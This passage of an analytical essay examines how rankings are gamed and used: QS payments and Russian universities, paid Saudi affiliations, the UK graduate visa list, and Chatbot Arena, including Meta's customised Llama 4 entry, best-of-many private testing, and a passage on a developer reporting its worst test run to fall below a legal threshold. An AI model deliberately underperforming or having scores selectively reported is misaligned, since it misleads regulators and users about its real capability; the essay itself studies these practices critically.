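A university could also try to improve its relationship with the company that ranked it. QS, a British company, publishes one of the best-known world rankings and sells the universities in it advertising, consultancy, data and places at events. It also sells a rating, QS Stars, which appears beside a university's name in the ranking table. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they rate pay them.

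QS does not publish what each university pays it, but Russian law requires universities to report large procurement contracts on a public website. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used these records to look for a connection between payments to QS and rankings. In a study released by Berkeley's Center for Studies in Higher Education and covered by Inside Higher Ed, he searched the records from 2013 to mid-2020 for the 28 Russian universities in the 2021 QS ranking. Of these, 22 had signed 94 contracts for QS services, worth about $2.9 million in total. The median contract was worth about $12,000, very little compared with the state funding at stake.

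Chirikov called a university a frequent client if it had at least five contracts, as about a quarter of the sample did. Between the 2016 and 2021 rankings, frequent clients rose 191 places on average and the others rose 74. This gap might only mean that ambitious, improving universities bought more services, so Chirikov checked the same universities in the ranking by Times Higher Education (THE), another British company, which had few contracts with Russian universities. Five of the six measures in the QS formula also appear in THE's, so a university that had really improved should have risen in both.

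In the THE ranking, the frequent clients did no better than the others. Chirikov subtracted the difference between the two groups in THE from the difference between them in QS, a method called difference-in-differences. He estimated that frequent clients had gained about 0.75 standard deviations, or 140 places, more in QS over five years than they would have without the contracts. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 1.42 standard deviations, or roughly 15 to 265 places. QS ranked many of these universities only in bands such as 501–550, so Chirikov had to use the midpoints.

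One possible route is the student–faculty ratio, which makes up 20% of the QS score and relies on data that universities supply themselves. On this measure, scored out of 100, frequent clients gained 14 points while the other universities gained nothing. A rise from 20 to 34 points would move a university up 174 places in a ranking based on this measure alone. Yet the staffing figures that the same universities gave to THE and to the Russian ministry showed no significant difference between the two groups. One would expect this pattern if QS accepted more generous figures from its frequent clients. However, the estimates narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08 with the THE data and 0.09 with the ministry's), so chance is a more plausible explanation here than for the overall ranks.

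Chirikov suspects unconscious bias, like the bias researchers have found among company auditors, and doesn't think that QS sold places. Definitions such as "full-time equivalent staff" leave room for interpretation, QS employees have to decide whether a university's figure is acceptable, and they have a reason to keep a good client happy. He told a webinar that this was worse than corruption, because people could find and fix corruption, whereas this problem was "integral to the business model" (The PIE News, *"Reconsider use of global rankings with conflicts of interest", sector told*, 2021).

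The result has other possible explanations. QS consultants might have taught clients which staff they could count. The universities would then have gamed the ranking with the company's help, but QS would not have favoured them when it checked their data. A university that cared about QS in particular might also have bought its services and worked harder on its QS submission, for example by putting more effort into nominating people for the academic reputation survey, which makes up 40% of the QS score. Chirikov answers a similar objection by arguing that ambitious managers would have inflated their figures for THE as well. That is a good answer if they wanted to rise in every ranking, but not if they had chosen to concentrate on QS. The contracts and the rises also happened over the same years, so some universities may have bought advertising to publicise a rise they had already achieved.

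The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that frequent clients did unusually well in QS without a matching improvement elsewhere. It gives weaker evidence that the contracts caused this, and no direct evidence of how QS employees treated anyone's data. Chirikov couldn't randomly assign contracts, and the sample of 28 universities was small.

QS denied that payments affected its ranking. A spokeswoman told Inside Higher Ed that QS's consultancy contracts stated that the work had "no direct relation to inclusion or improvement in any international rankings". Employees who compiled the rankings also had to follow a conflict-of-interest policy. QS later told The PIE News that its ranking team was functionally independent and that it supported transparency in procurement. These safeguards are relevant but wouldn't necessarily prevent unconscious bias, and QS offered no data to contradict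 Chirikov's. Chirikov complained that ranking companies were asking universities to take their word for it.

THE may have a milder version of the same problem. The economist Julien Jacqmin found that universities that advertised with THE rose in its ranking, although they might have improved and advertised at the same time. THE replied that it kept its commercial products separate from its rankings and that the accounting firm PwC had audited the rankings from 2016 to 2019.

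The Russian government could itself have limited the conflict of interest by forbidding universities in the project from paying ranking companies for consultancy. Philip Altbach, an American scholar of higher education who sat on the project's commission, recalled that members had urged such a ban early on. "That was not listened to," he said. The state therefore funded universities partly for rising in the rankings while allowing them to pay the companies that produced those rankings.

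Russia also had no control over the companies that ranked its universities. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the chief executive of QS said the company would leave Russian universities out of new rankings and pause its work with Russian customers. Inside Higher Ed later reported that new QS rankings seemed to break this promise and that the statement had disappeared from the company's website. Project 5-100 had already ended when QS made the announcement. If it had still been running, a private company's response to the war could have deprived every participating university of one of the measures used to set its funding.

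### Paying scientists to change their address

Some Saudi universities rose by a different route, which required no influence over a ranking body. The Academic Ranking of World Universities, usually called the Shanghai ranking, bases a fifth of a university's score on how many Highly Cited Researchers it has. These are scientists on a list that the data company Clarivate compiles from the most cited 1% of papers. There are only a few thousand worldwide, and SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions* estimates that adding one can lift a university by more than 100 places.

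A scientist can list more than one employer. In 2014, Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* reported that the university, in Jeddah, rose to second in the world for highly cited researchers when the count included secondary affiliations as well as primary ones. It had 163, behind only the University of California system with 198. Harvard had 106 counting primary affiliations alone. Few of the scientists on the Saudi university's list could have done most of their work there.

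The obvious remedy was to credit only the primary affiliation, as the Shanghai ranking now does. Some scientists then named a Saudi university as their primary employer and moved their real one to second place. SIRIS Academic, a consultancy, examined 139 cases worldwide between 2014 and 2022, and says in *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* that many of the secondary affiliations turned out to be the scientists' main employers. The Spanish newspaper *El País* found that some were paid to switch. One payment scheme reached €70,000 a year, according to *Dozens of the world's most cited scientists stop falsely claiming to work in Saudi Arabia*, a summary of the newspaper's reporting.

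Hiring a famous scientist can improve a university, if the scientist teaches there, runs a laboratory or trains students. Here, scientists often changed their listed affiliation without moving their work. This could also harm their real employers, which lost credit in the ranking. SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions* (2023) describes Rafael Luque, a chemist with a full-time post at the University of Córdoba in Spain, who was suspended without pay for 13 years for giving the wrong affiliation on his research.

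Clarivate responded by scrutinising its list more closely. In 2024 it excluded about 2,000 researchers worldwide for various kinds of misconduct, including false affiliation. The summary of *El País*'s reporting says the number of highly cited scientists falsely claiming Saudi affiliations fell by 76%. Later figures also point to a large drop. KAUST (2025), the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, announced that its 16 highly cited researchers made up 59% of the Saudi total, which implies about 27 nationwide. Fifteen of the 16 were on KAUST's own faculty. Public exposure and a stricter data provider seem to have stopped most of the practice, but universities could benefit from it for several years before that.

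### An index of suspicious publishing

Journalists exposed the Saudi affiliations partly by looking into individual scientists' jobs, which is slow. Lokman Meho, an information scientist and librarian at the American University of Beirut, has tried to detect gaming from publication statistics. His 2025 preprint *Gaming the Metrics?* examines universities whose output grew unusually fast, in one case by 965%. Over the same period, their researchers became much less likely to be the first or corresponding author, who usually led the work. This could happen if a university added its name to papers that others had mostly written. Meho also found unusually prolific authors, groups who repeatedly cited one another, and rising numbers of retractions.

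None of these signs proves misconduct. A university that joins a large international physics project will also appear on many papers that its staff did not lead. Meho therefore built the Research Integrity Risk Index from two narrower measures. One is the rate at which journals retract a university's papers, and the other is the share of its papers in journals that Scopus or Web of Science later removed for poor practices. By October 2025 he had added self-citation as a third measure and planned a fourth that would count retracted papers' lead authors (Meho, 2025, *From Risk to Resilience*).

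The index drew objections almost at once. In *Rethinking the RI² Index*, published in the *Oman Observer*, Aya Akkawi complained that the index based a university's integrity score on only two indicators. Other researchers have called for it to be properly validated and adjusted for regional differences before anyone treats it as a global standard. Meho concedes that his indicators don't capture every aspect of research integrity. They do make some kinds of gaming less attractive, since a university that publishes large numbers of papers in weak journals may rise in one table and look worse in another. The index was still in use in August 2026, when Moho Amer (2026) reported in *Moroccan Universities Face Research Integrity Concerns in New Global Index* that none of the 12 Moroccan universities it covered had reached its two lowest-risk categories.

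Meho has also published a guide to improving a university's standing in the index, which gives managers a new score to work on. Some ways of raising that score would be real improvements, such as keeping researchers away from disreputable journals. Retractions are harder to use as a target, because a university can reduce them by preventing bad papers or by declining to investigate them. The American University of Beirut's *In the Media* lists a September 2025 report that India's rankings had begun to penalise retractions. Under a rule like that, a university can lose points for finding fraud in its own laboratories and asking journals to withdraw the papers.

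## Visas for graduates of top-ranked universities

Britain uses university rankings to help decide which foreign graduates may live and work in the country, whereas in Russia a university's rank affected its budget. The High Potential Individual visa, which opened on 30 May 2022, lets recent graduates of certain non-UK universities stay without a job offer for two years, or three if they have a doctorate. Graduates can't change their university's rank, and the university gets no money from the visa.

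### How the rule works

Under the original rule, a university qualified if it was in the top 50 of at least two of three world rankings: Times Higher Education (THE), QS and the Shanghai ranking. Each year, the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, compiles the results into a Global Universities List and publishes it around the start of November, once all three rankings are out.

Under the Home Office's *High Potential Individual caseworker guidance* (2026), an applicant needs 70 points: 50 for a degree from a listed university, 10 for English and 10 for savings, usually of at least £1,270. All 70 points are compulsory. Perfect English can't make up for a degree from an unlisted university, so the list works as an automatic trigger.

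Applicants must have received their degree in the past five years, from a university on the list for the date of the degree. Each list covers degrees from 1 November to 31 October of the following year. In the guidance's example, someone received a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon University on 30 August 2017 and applied in June 2022. The application was within the five years, but the caseworker must refuse it because Carnegie Mellon was not on the list published in November 2016. The rule protects graduates if their university drops off a later list, but students choose a university before anyone knows which list will apply to them.

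On 4 November 2025 the government extended the cut-off from the top 50 to the top 100 and capped the scheme at 8,000 applications a year. The Home Secretary can also exclude a university, for example if including it would undermine national security or foreign policy, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Statement of Changes in Immigration Rules* (2025).

Few people have used the visa. Times Higher Education's *‘High potential individual’ visa to expand to more universities* (2025) reports roughly 4,500 main applicants between May 2022 and June 2024. Chambers, a legal directory that publishes law firms' articles, reports 2,145 grants in the latest 12 months of statistics available when the expansion took effect. Faegre Drinker's *14 Oct. 2025 Statement of Changes* (2025) says the expansion was expected to raise annual use from 2,000 to 4,000, so the government's cap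 is twice the expected demand.

The top-100 rule still applied in early November 2026. The new list has 82 universities, according to *No Bangladeshi, other South Asian university makes UK’s 2026 HPI list* (2026), an article on the news site bdnews24. The article wrongly gives the cut-off as 50. Three top-50 lists have 150 places in total, and each eligible university must appear on at least two of them, so no more than about 75 could qualify.

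In the Budget of 28 October 2026, reproduced in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe's 'most pro-business migration system'*, the government promised to extend the visa further, to graduates of the top 150 institutions. *UK to raise HPI visa cap as eligibility expands* (O'Flynn, 2026) also reports a "proportional increase" in the cap. If that means proportional to the ranking cut-off, the new cap would be 12,000.

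### Three years of graduates from Delft

Moving a few places in the rankings can change whether a university's graduates qualify, as happened with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Delft was missing from the 2022 list of 40 universities, which Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2023) reproduces from a government answer to a parliamentary question. It joined the list the following year, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s ‘high potential’ visa still ‘too focused on US universities’* (2023). By 2024 it was off the list again, according to the names in Chambers' *Latest eligible universities to apply for UK’s High Potential Individual visa*.

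| Date of degree | QS rank | THE rank | Eligible under the top-50 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 | 61 | 70 | No |
| Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | 47 | 48 | Yes |
| Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 49 | 56 | No |

If three people received the same master's degree from Delft in August of 2023, 2024 and 2025, only the 2024 graduate could get the visa under the top-50 rule.

Delft got onto the list largely because both rankings changed their methods in 2023. TU Delft (2023) named THE's new method as the main reason for its 22-place rise. The university also said, when announcing its QS result, that QS's new method had boosted its rank there. Universities usually prefer to credit their own work, so these statements are fairly good evidence. The new methods also didn't have to account for much of either rise to get Delft onto the list. If THE's new method had added just three of the 22 places, Delft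 would have been 51st without it and missed the list. In QS, four of the 14 places would have been enough.

Delft's exit from the list in 2024 had a different cause. *Times Higher Education Ranking*, an article in the university's newspaper, Delta, reports that Delft lost ground in THE on its reputation for teaching and research. In QS it slipped only from 47th to 49th, and TU Delft reported that it had scored higher than the year before on eight of the nine QS measures, though lower on citations per faculty member. Delft would have stayed on the list if it had also been in Shanghai's top 50, so it must have been relying on both QS and THE, and dropping out of the top 50 in either was enough to remove it. Requiring two rankings guards against one odd result, but it offers less protection when two rankings change their methods in the same year.

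Other universities also moved on and off the list. The University of Texas at Austin was on it in 2022, off it in 2023 and back in 2024, so its graduates of May 2024 were ineligible while those of May 2023 and May 2025 qualified. Of Munich's two large universities, LMU was on the launch list and the Technical University was not, even though THE ranked it 38th. A year later, the Technical University was on the list and LMU was not. The universities of Queensland and Illinois dropped off in 2023. They were 51st and joint 52nd in a copy of the Shanghai ranking from about that time, in Atavatan Turkmenistan's *Academic Ranking of World Universities* (2024).

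The government removed some of these differences in November 2025, when it raised the cut-off and rewrote the lists for 2020 to 2024, according to the update log for UK Visas and Immigration's *High Potential Individual visa* (2022). It added Delft and other universities to earlier lists. The graduate of August 2023 therefore became eligible more than two years after leaving Delft and can apply until August 2028, though many such graduates will have settled into jobs elsewhere by then.

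### Legal power for private rankings

The rules name the three rankings but don't fix how their publishers calculate them, so when QS changed its method in 2023, it also changed who could get a visa, without Parliament's involvement. The government had to put its 2025 expansion before Parliament, as it does with any change to the Immigration Rules.

QS added measures of sustainability, employment outcomes and international research networks to its rankings, which a senior executive said reflected the priorities of "increasingly socially conscious students", according to BusinessGhana's *20th QS World University Rankings unveiled*. These measures make sense in a guide for people choosing a university, but apart from employment outcomes, they have little to do with how well a graduate would do in a British job.

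The scores can also be hard to explain. *Dutch universities score higher in new QS ranking*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's newspaper *Cursor*, reports that Delft scored 98 out of 100 for sustainability and Eindhoven 18. It criticizes QS's scoring as not always traceable. Sustainability counted for 5% of the total, so the gap was worth four points out of 100 overall.

A graduate who thinks a ranking is wrong has little chance of challenging it through the visa system. Under Home Office guidance, people refused permission to stay have no right of appeal. They can ask for an administrative review if they think a caseworker made an error, but reading the list correctly does not count as an error, even if the ranking is wrong.

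There is still a case for using outside rankings. If ministers chose the universities, other governments would lobby them, and ministers might favour countries they wanted a trade deal with. A private ranking is harder for ministers to influence, although QS has commercial ties to universities it ranks. A government could instead run its own assessment, but outsiders might find that harder to check, especially if it were secret. The Home Office has also kept some control, since it can exclude universities, move the cut-off or stop using a ranking.

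An AI law that named a private benchmark would create the same dependence unless it specified a version. The benchmark's owner might replace old questions with harder ones for good scientific reasons, and several models could then fall below the legal threshold without having changed. Specifying a version would prevent this, but the law would then have to keep using the old questions.

### When a university leaves a ranking

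A university can also lose its rank by choice. Utrecht University was 66th in THE's ranking when it stopped taking part in 2023, and it disappeared from the next edition, according to DutchNews.nl's *Delft is highest ranked Dutch university in new Times Ed list* (2023). Cursor's *Utrecht University boycotts THE rankings* says the university's rating had not dropped.

Utrecht's withdrawal from THE made no difference to the visa at the time, because the university was outside the top 50 in both THE (66th) and the Shanghai ranking (about 52nd). Under the top-100 rule, those two ranks would have been enough. Without a THE rank, Utrecht had to be in the top 100 of both Shanghai and QS. Chambers names Delft, Amsterdam and Groningen as Dutch universities that joined the list in November 2025, but not Utrecht. The withdrawal therefore probably kept Utrecht's graduates from qualifying for the visa.

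The effect probably differs by graduation year, because the government also rewrote the old lists. Someone who graduated from Utrecht in August 2023, when the university still had a THE rank, should now qualify, but someone who graduated in August 2024 probably doesn't. When Utrecht withdrew from the ranking, it couldn't have known that the British government would attach this consequence two years later.

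The effect of a boycott also depends on how the ranking body treats missing data. U.S. News kept ranking Yale's law school using public data after Yale withdrew, so a visa rule based on that ranking would still have covered Yale's graduates. THE left Utrecht out, and the Home Office guidance mentions a power to exclude universities that qualify but none to add one that a ranking has omitted. When a top-100 university drops out of a ranking, the one in 101st place enters the top 100, which can help its graduates.

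### Who is left out

American universities have dominated every list, although their share has fallen.

| List published | Cut-off | Universities | In the US | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (launch) | Top 50 | 37 | 20 | 54% |
| November 2022 | Top 50 | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| November 2023 | Top 50 | 39 | 19 | 49% |
| November 2024 | Top 50 | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| November 2025 | Top 100 | 80 | 33 | 41% |
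| November 2026 | Top 100 | 82 | 34 | 41% |

The launch list had no universities in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Doubling the cut-off added no Indian universities, and the list still had none from South Asia in November 2026. By then it had 22 universities in Asia, including six in mainland China and five in Hong Kong.

Only three European Union universities were on the launch list. Science|Business' *UK visa scheme for top graduates all but excludes EU universities* (2022) partly attributes this to France and Germany doing much of their research in separate institutes, such as those of the Max Planck Society. That research doesn't count towards any university's rank. A German graduate's chance of a British visa therefore depends partly on how Germany organises its research.

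The rule favours people who studied in wealthy countries, but it favours people who come from those countries less than many critics said. In a Home Office evaluation, 17% of visa holders came from India, more than from China, although no Indian university was on the list. About 55% of holders had attended an American university. Indians can qualify only if they studied at a listed university abroad, which usually takes money or a scholarship, so the visa excludes equally able people who studied in India.

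Critics also doubted that employers can learn much about graduates from their university's research. The Shanghai ranking measures only research, and THE gives research more weight than teaching. Times Higher Education's *UK visa scheme for graduates of ‘top 50’ universities ‘elitist’* (2022) reports that David Price, a former vice-provost for research at University College London, objected that many excellent students don't go to the universities that do well on such criteria. Even a perfect measure of a university's average graduate would be a poor guide to any one person, yet the scheme accepts the weakest graduate of a university ranked 20th and excludes the best graduate of one ranked 120th.

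Phil Baty, who was responsible for THE's ranking method, had doubts too. When the visa opened, he wrote on LinkedIn, "This isn't what we had in mind when creating the ranking." He thought the list would exclude many talented people from universities that didn't fit the rankings' focus on research.

The Home Office's evaluation can't show whether rank is a good proxy, because it had no comparison group from lower-ranked universities. Of the 656 visa holders who responded, 78% had jobs, and almost half of those earned more than £40,000. But a third of respondents were working below the skill level they had hoped for, and many said that employers were put off by a visa lasting only two years.

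Alex Proudfoot, who represents private colleges in Britain, objected that the scheme undercut the country's own efforts to recruit foreign students, because graduates of listed universities had five years to apply for a visa while foreign graduates of British universities had two.

The Home Office defended its choice by calling the sources "three of the world's most reliable university rankings lists". It said that combining them gave independent validation and that new universities could move up the rankings and join. New universities can join, but *High Potential Individual* (2022), an analysis by the immigration law firm Laura Devine, found that the geographical make-up of the lists had barely changed over six years.

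The better argument for the rule is that it is simple and cheap to run. A caseworker only has to check a university's name against a list, and applicants can do the same before paying the £880 fee. In the evaluation, 78% of respondents said applying was easy. Judging each person's potential would take expert assessors and produce its own mistakes and inconsistencies. The government could reasonably accept a crude test for a scheme that admits a few thousand people a year. But this doesn't explain why the cutoff should be 50, 100 or 150. Joanna Hunt, an immigration lawyer who liked how straightforward the visa was, called the top-50 limit "arbitrary" and suggested it might as well have been 80.

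### Softer cut-offs in Hong Kong and Shanghai

Hong Kong's Top Talent Pass Scheme, which opened in December 2022, also admits graduates of top-100 universities, but it uses four rankings, and a place in one of them can be enough. This makes its list longer and more varied. Hong Kong Talent Engage, a government office, names the University of São Paulo and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile among the eligible institutions. Graduates of unlisted universities can still qualify through a separate route for people with very high incomes. Because a single ranking can be enough, one publisher's change of method can add a university to the list.

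Shanghai has used university rankings to decide how soon graduates can apply for permanent household registration. Under a policy it announced in 2022, Chinese graduates returning from a top-50 university could apply as soon as they had a full-time job in the city. Those from universities ranked 51st to 100th first had to pay social insurance for six months. If a university fell from 50th to 51st place, its graduates would have to wait six months longer, whereas under Britain's original rule the same fall could make them ineligible for a visa.

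Britain could also soften its cut-off by averaging ranks over several years, as U.S. News now does with law graduates' job results. Over the three years in the table above, Delft averaged 52nd in QS and 58th in THE, so it would still have missed the top 50 in 2024, but one unusual year would have had less effect on who qualified.

### Have universities responded?

No published study appears to show that a university has changed its behaviour to get onto a visa list. The Home Office's evaluation surveyed visa holders and did not cover universities. The British case is therefore useful evidence about arbitrary cut-offs and the power of ranking bodies, but it provides little evidence on whether universities game the rankings.

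Universities probably have little reason to respond. The 2,145 visas granted in the year before the expansion average about 50 for each of the 42 universities then on the list. A place on the list might attract a few extra applicants, whereas Russian universities could gain or lose hundreds of millions of roubles a year. Universities near the cut-off also want a higher rank for other reasons, so it would be hard to tell whether the visa had made them try harder.

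Individuals have a much stronger incentive to cheat. They can't change a university's rank, but they can forge a degree from a university that already qualifies. The Home Office therefore requires applicants to have Ecctis verify their degrees. Ecctis is a service that checks whether foreign qualifications are genuine and equivalent to British ones.

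## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 episode

AI developers pay close attention to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, whereas universities have little reason to care about a British visa list. A high rank on the leaderboard brings press coverage, customers and investors, but no legal rights or duties. These benefits were enough to lead Meta to enter a version of its Llama 4 model in 2025 that differed from the one it released to the public.

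Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It has since become a company, which renamed the site LMArena and later Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, counted more than 3 million votes in its first two years.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types in a question or request, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names. Because visitors supply the questions, there is no fixed answer key for a developer to obtain in advance. Visitors can also ask for things that multiple-choice tests leave out, such as a poem or a difficult email. But a vote records only which answer someone preferred, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a correct one because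 it is more charming.

Raw win rates would be misleading, since a model can win often by facing weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a single strength score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the Arena's scale, which follows the chess rating convention, a model rated d points above its opponent should win with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

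Suppose model A beats model B in 640 of 1,000 battles, and B beats model C in 640 of another 1,000. Odds of 640 to 360 correspond to a rating gap of 100 points, so if C's rating is 1,200, B's is 1,300 and A's is 1,400. A should then beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Real results are never this consistent, so a computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

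The Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. With 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of a rating is about 11 points. That is a small difference in quality, since a model with an 11-point lead should win only about 52% of its battles, but it can move a model several places where many ratings are close together.

### Meta's two Mavericks

Over the first weekend of April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this score put it in second place.

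People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one on the Arena, and several testers noticed that it performed worse. The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The Arena also tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

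The Arena put most of the blame on Meta. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have stated plainly that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Arena also promised to tighten its rules.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says the Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said quality varied because the services hosting the models needed several days to set them up properly. That might explain some of the early complaints, but not why Meta had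 entered a different model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own company and criticised Meta on other points too, but his account of the benchmarks fits what the Arena found.

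Maverick's fall from second to 32nd place makes the difference in quality look larger than it was. The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between models' scores were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at its launch, based on an index of many benchmarks.

The Arena's "style control" setting is meant to separate the content of answers from their length and formatting. With it on, the experimental Maverick dropped only from second place to fifth, so the two versions probably differed in ways the setting did not measure, such as tone.

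A pleasant chat style is a real benefit if the model customers get has it. If Meta had released the experimental version, its rank would have fairly measured how much Arena visitors liked it. The result was misleading because Meta used it to advertise a model that wrote differently.

### Secret entries

Singh and colleagues published their audit later that April. They combined public records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. These records leave out unreleased models, which developers can enter under code names, so the researchers looked for those models themselves. From January to March 2025, they used a program to collect 5,864 battles from the site, about 150 a day, and to ask the models in each battle who they were and who had trained them.

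On the main leaderboard, 27 of the disguised models identified themselves as Meta's. Google had 10, Amazon seven, and many developers one or none. The researchers found 16 more from Meta on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. They saw no private entries from university laboratories.

These counts are approximate because models are sometimes wrong about who made them, and the researchers could not trace 14 disguised models. The period also included the weeks before Llama 4's release, so Meta may have looked unusually active. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they couldn't show how much Meta gained from its 27 variants, or that the experimental Maverick was the best of them.

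Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models competed on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they had started the study because Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was later published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with an abstract that attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

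### Choosing the best of many tries

Private testing can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1,300. After 1,000 votes each, their measured ratings will typically be off by about 11 points in either direction by chance. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. The developer can then publish a score of about 1,322 and keep the other 26 private.

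| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points, after 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The first few extra variants help most. Going from one to ten adds 17 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds three.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

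LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that published only the score of 1,069 would have benefited from that noise.

The Arena had a better argument about the size of the effect. In a summary of their simulations, Singh and colleagues say that testing ten variants could add about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. The Arena objected that such results depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The bell-curve calculation gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, and somewhat less if many battles end in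 ties, so the Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes only from luck.

In practice, the variants developers test differ in their true ratings. Suppose those ratings vary across 27 variants with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement again has a standard error of 11. The best score will be about 46 points above the average variant's true rating. Roughly 35 of those points reflect a real advantage with the Arena's voters, and the other 11 are luck. As new votes came in, the 11 points would gradually disappear and the 35 would remain.

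The Arena regards that remaining gain as a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best models. That view is fair if the developer releases the winning variant and its customers want what Arena voters want. The testing is less helpful to a company that needs a model to check contracts, because the variant with the most charming answers could be no better at checking them, or even worse.

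A developer that wanted a low score could use the same method and report its worst result. Suppose the legal threshold is 90% on a 1,000-question test, and a model averages 91%. If each attempt used a new random set of questions, the model would score below 90% about one time in eight. Over 27 attempts, the chance of at least one such score would be about 97%. Repeating the same 1,000 questions would help less, because the model would tend to get the same ones wrong each time. The developer could still try slightly different versions of the model until one scored below the threshold.

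### Who gets the visitors' questions

Developers also learn what visitors ask, because the Arena sends the questions to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models, which meet stricter conditions.

The Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its battles and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The disagreement was mostly about labels, since the researchers' two categories add up to 38.6%, close to the Arena's figure.

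Several of the Arena's practices gave developers unequal shares of the questions. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. The Arena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable for visitors. Private entries also raised a developer's share. Cohere's rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Developers that ran their own models saw every question sent to them, while those whose models ran on another company's servers could often request only 20%.

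The Arena also stopped showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. Retired models keep their old results while visitors' questions change. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

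To see whether this mattered, the researchers simulated 2,000 battles among four models as the tasks gradually changed. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, including the order of the remaining models. The Arena says it adjusts its ratings for how often each model appears. That can correct for unequal numbers of battles, but it can't show how a retired model would have answered later questions.

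### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the questions on a test. The model can then repeat answers it has seen without being able to solve similar problems. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people often post test questions.

The Arena is less exposed to this than a fixed test, but many of its questions recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 one-question conversations with Cohere's models from between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's questions were duplicates or near-duplicates. In January, 7.3% of December's questions came up again word for word, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer with December's questions had therefore already seen some of January's.

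The researchers then measured how much such data could help a model. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena battles. Each version answered the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a fixed test the Arena had built from visitors' difficult questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier Meta model. The researchers also tested the versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

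| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

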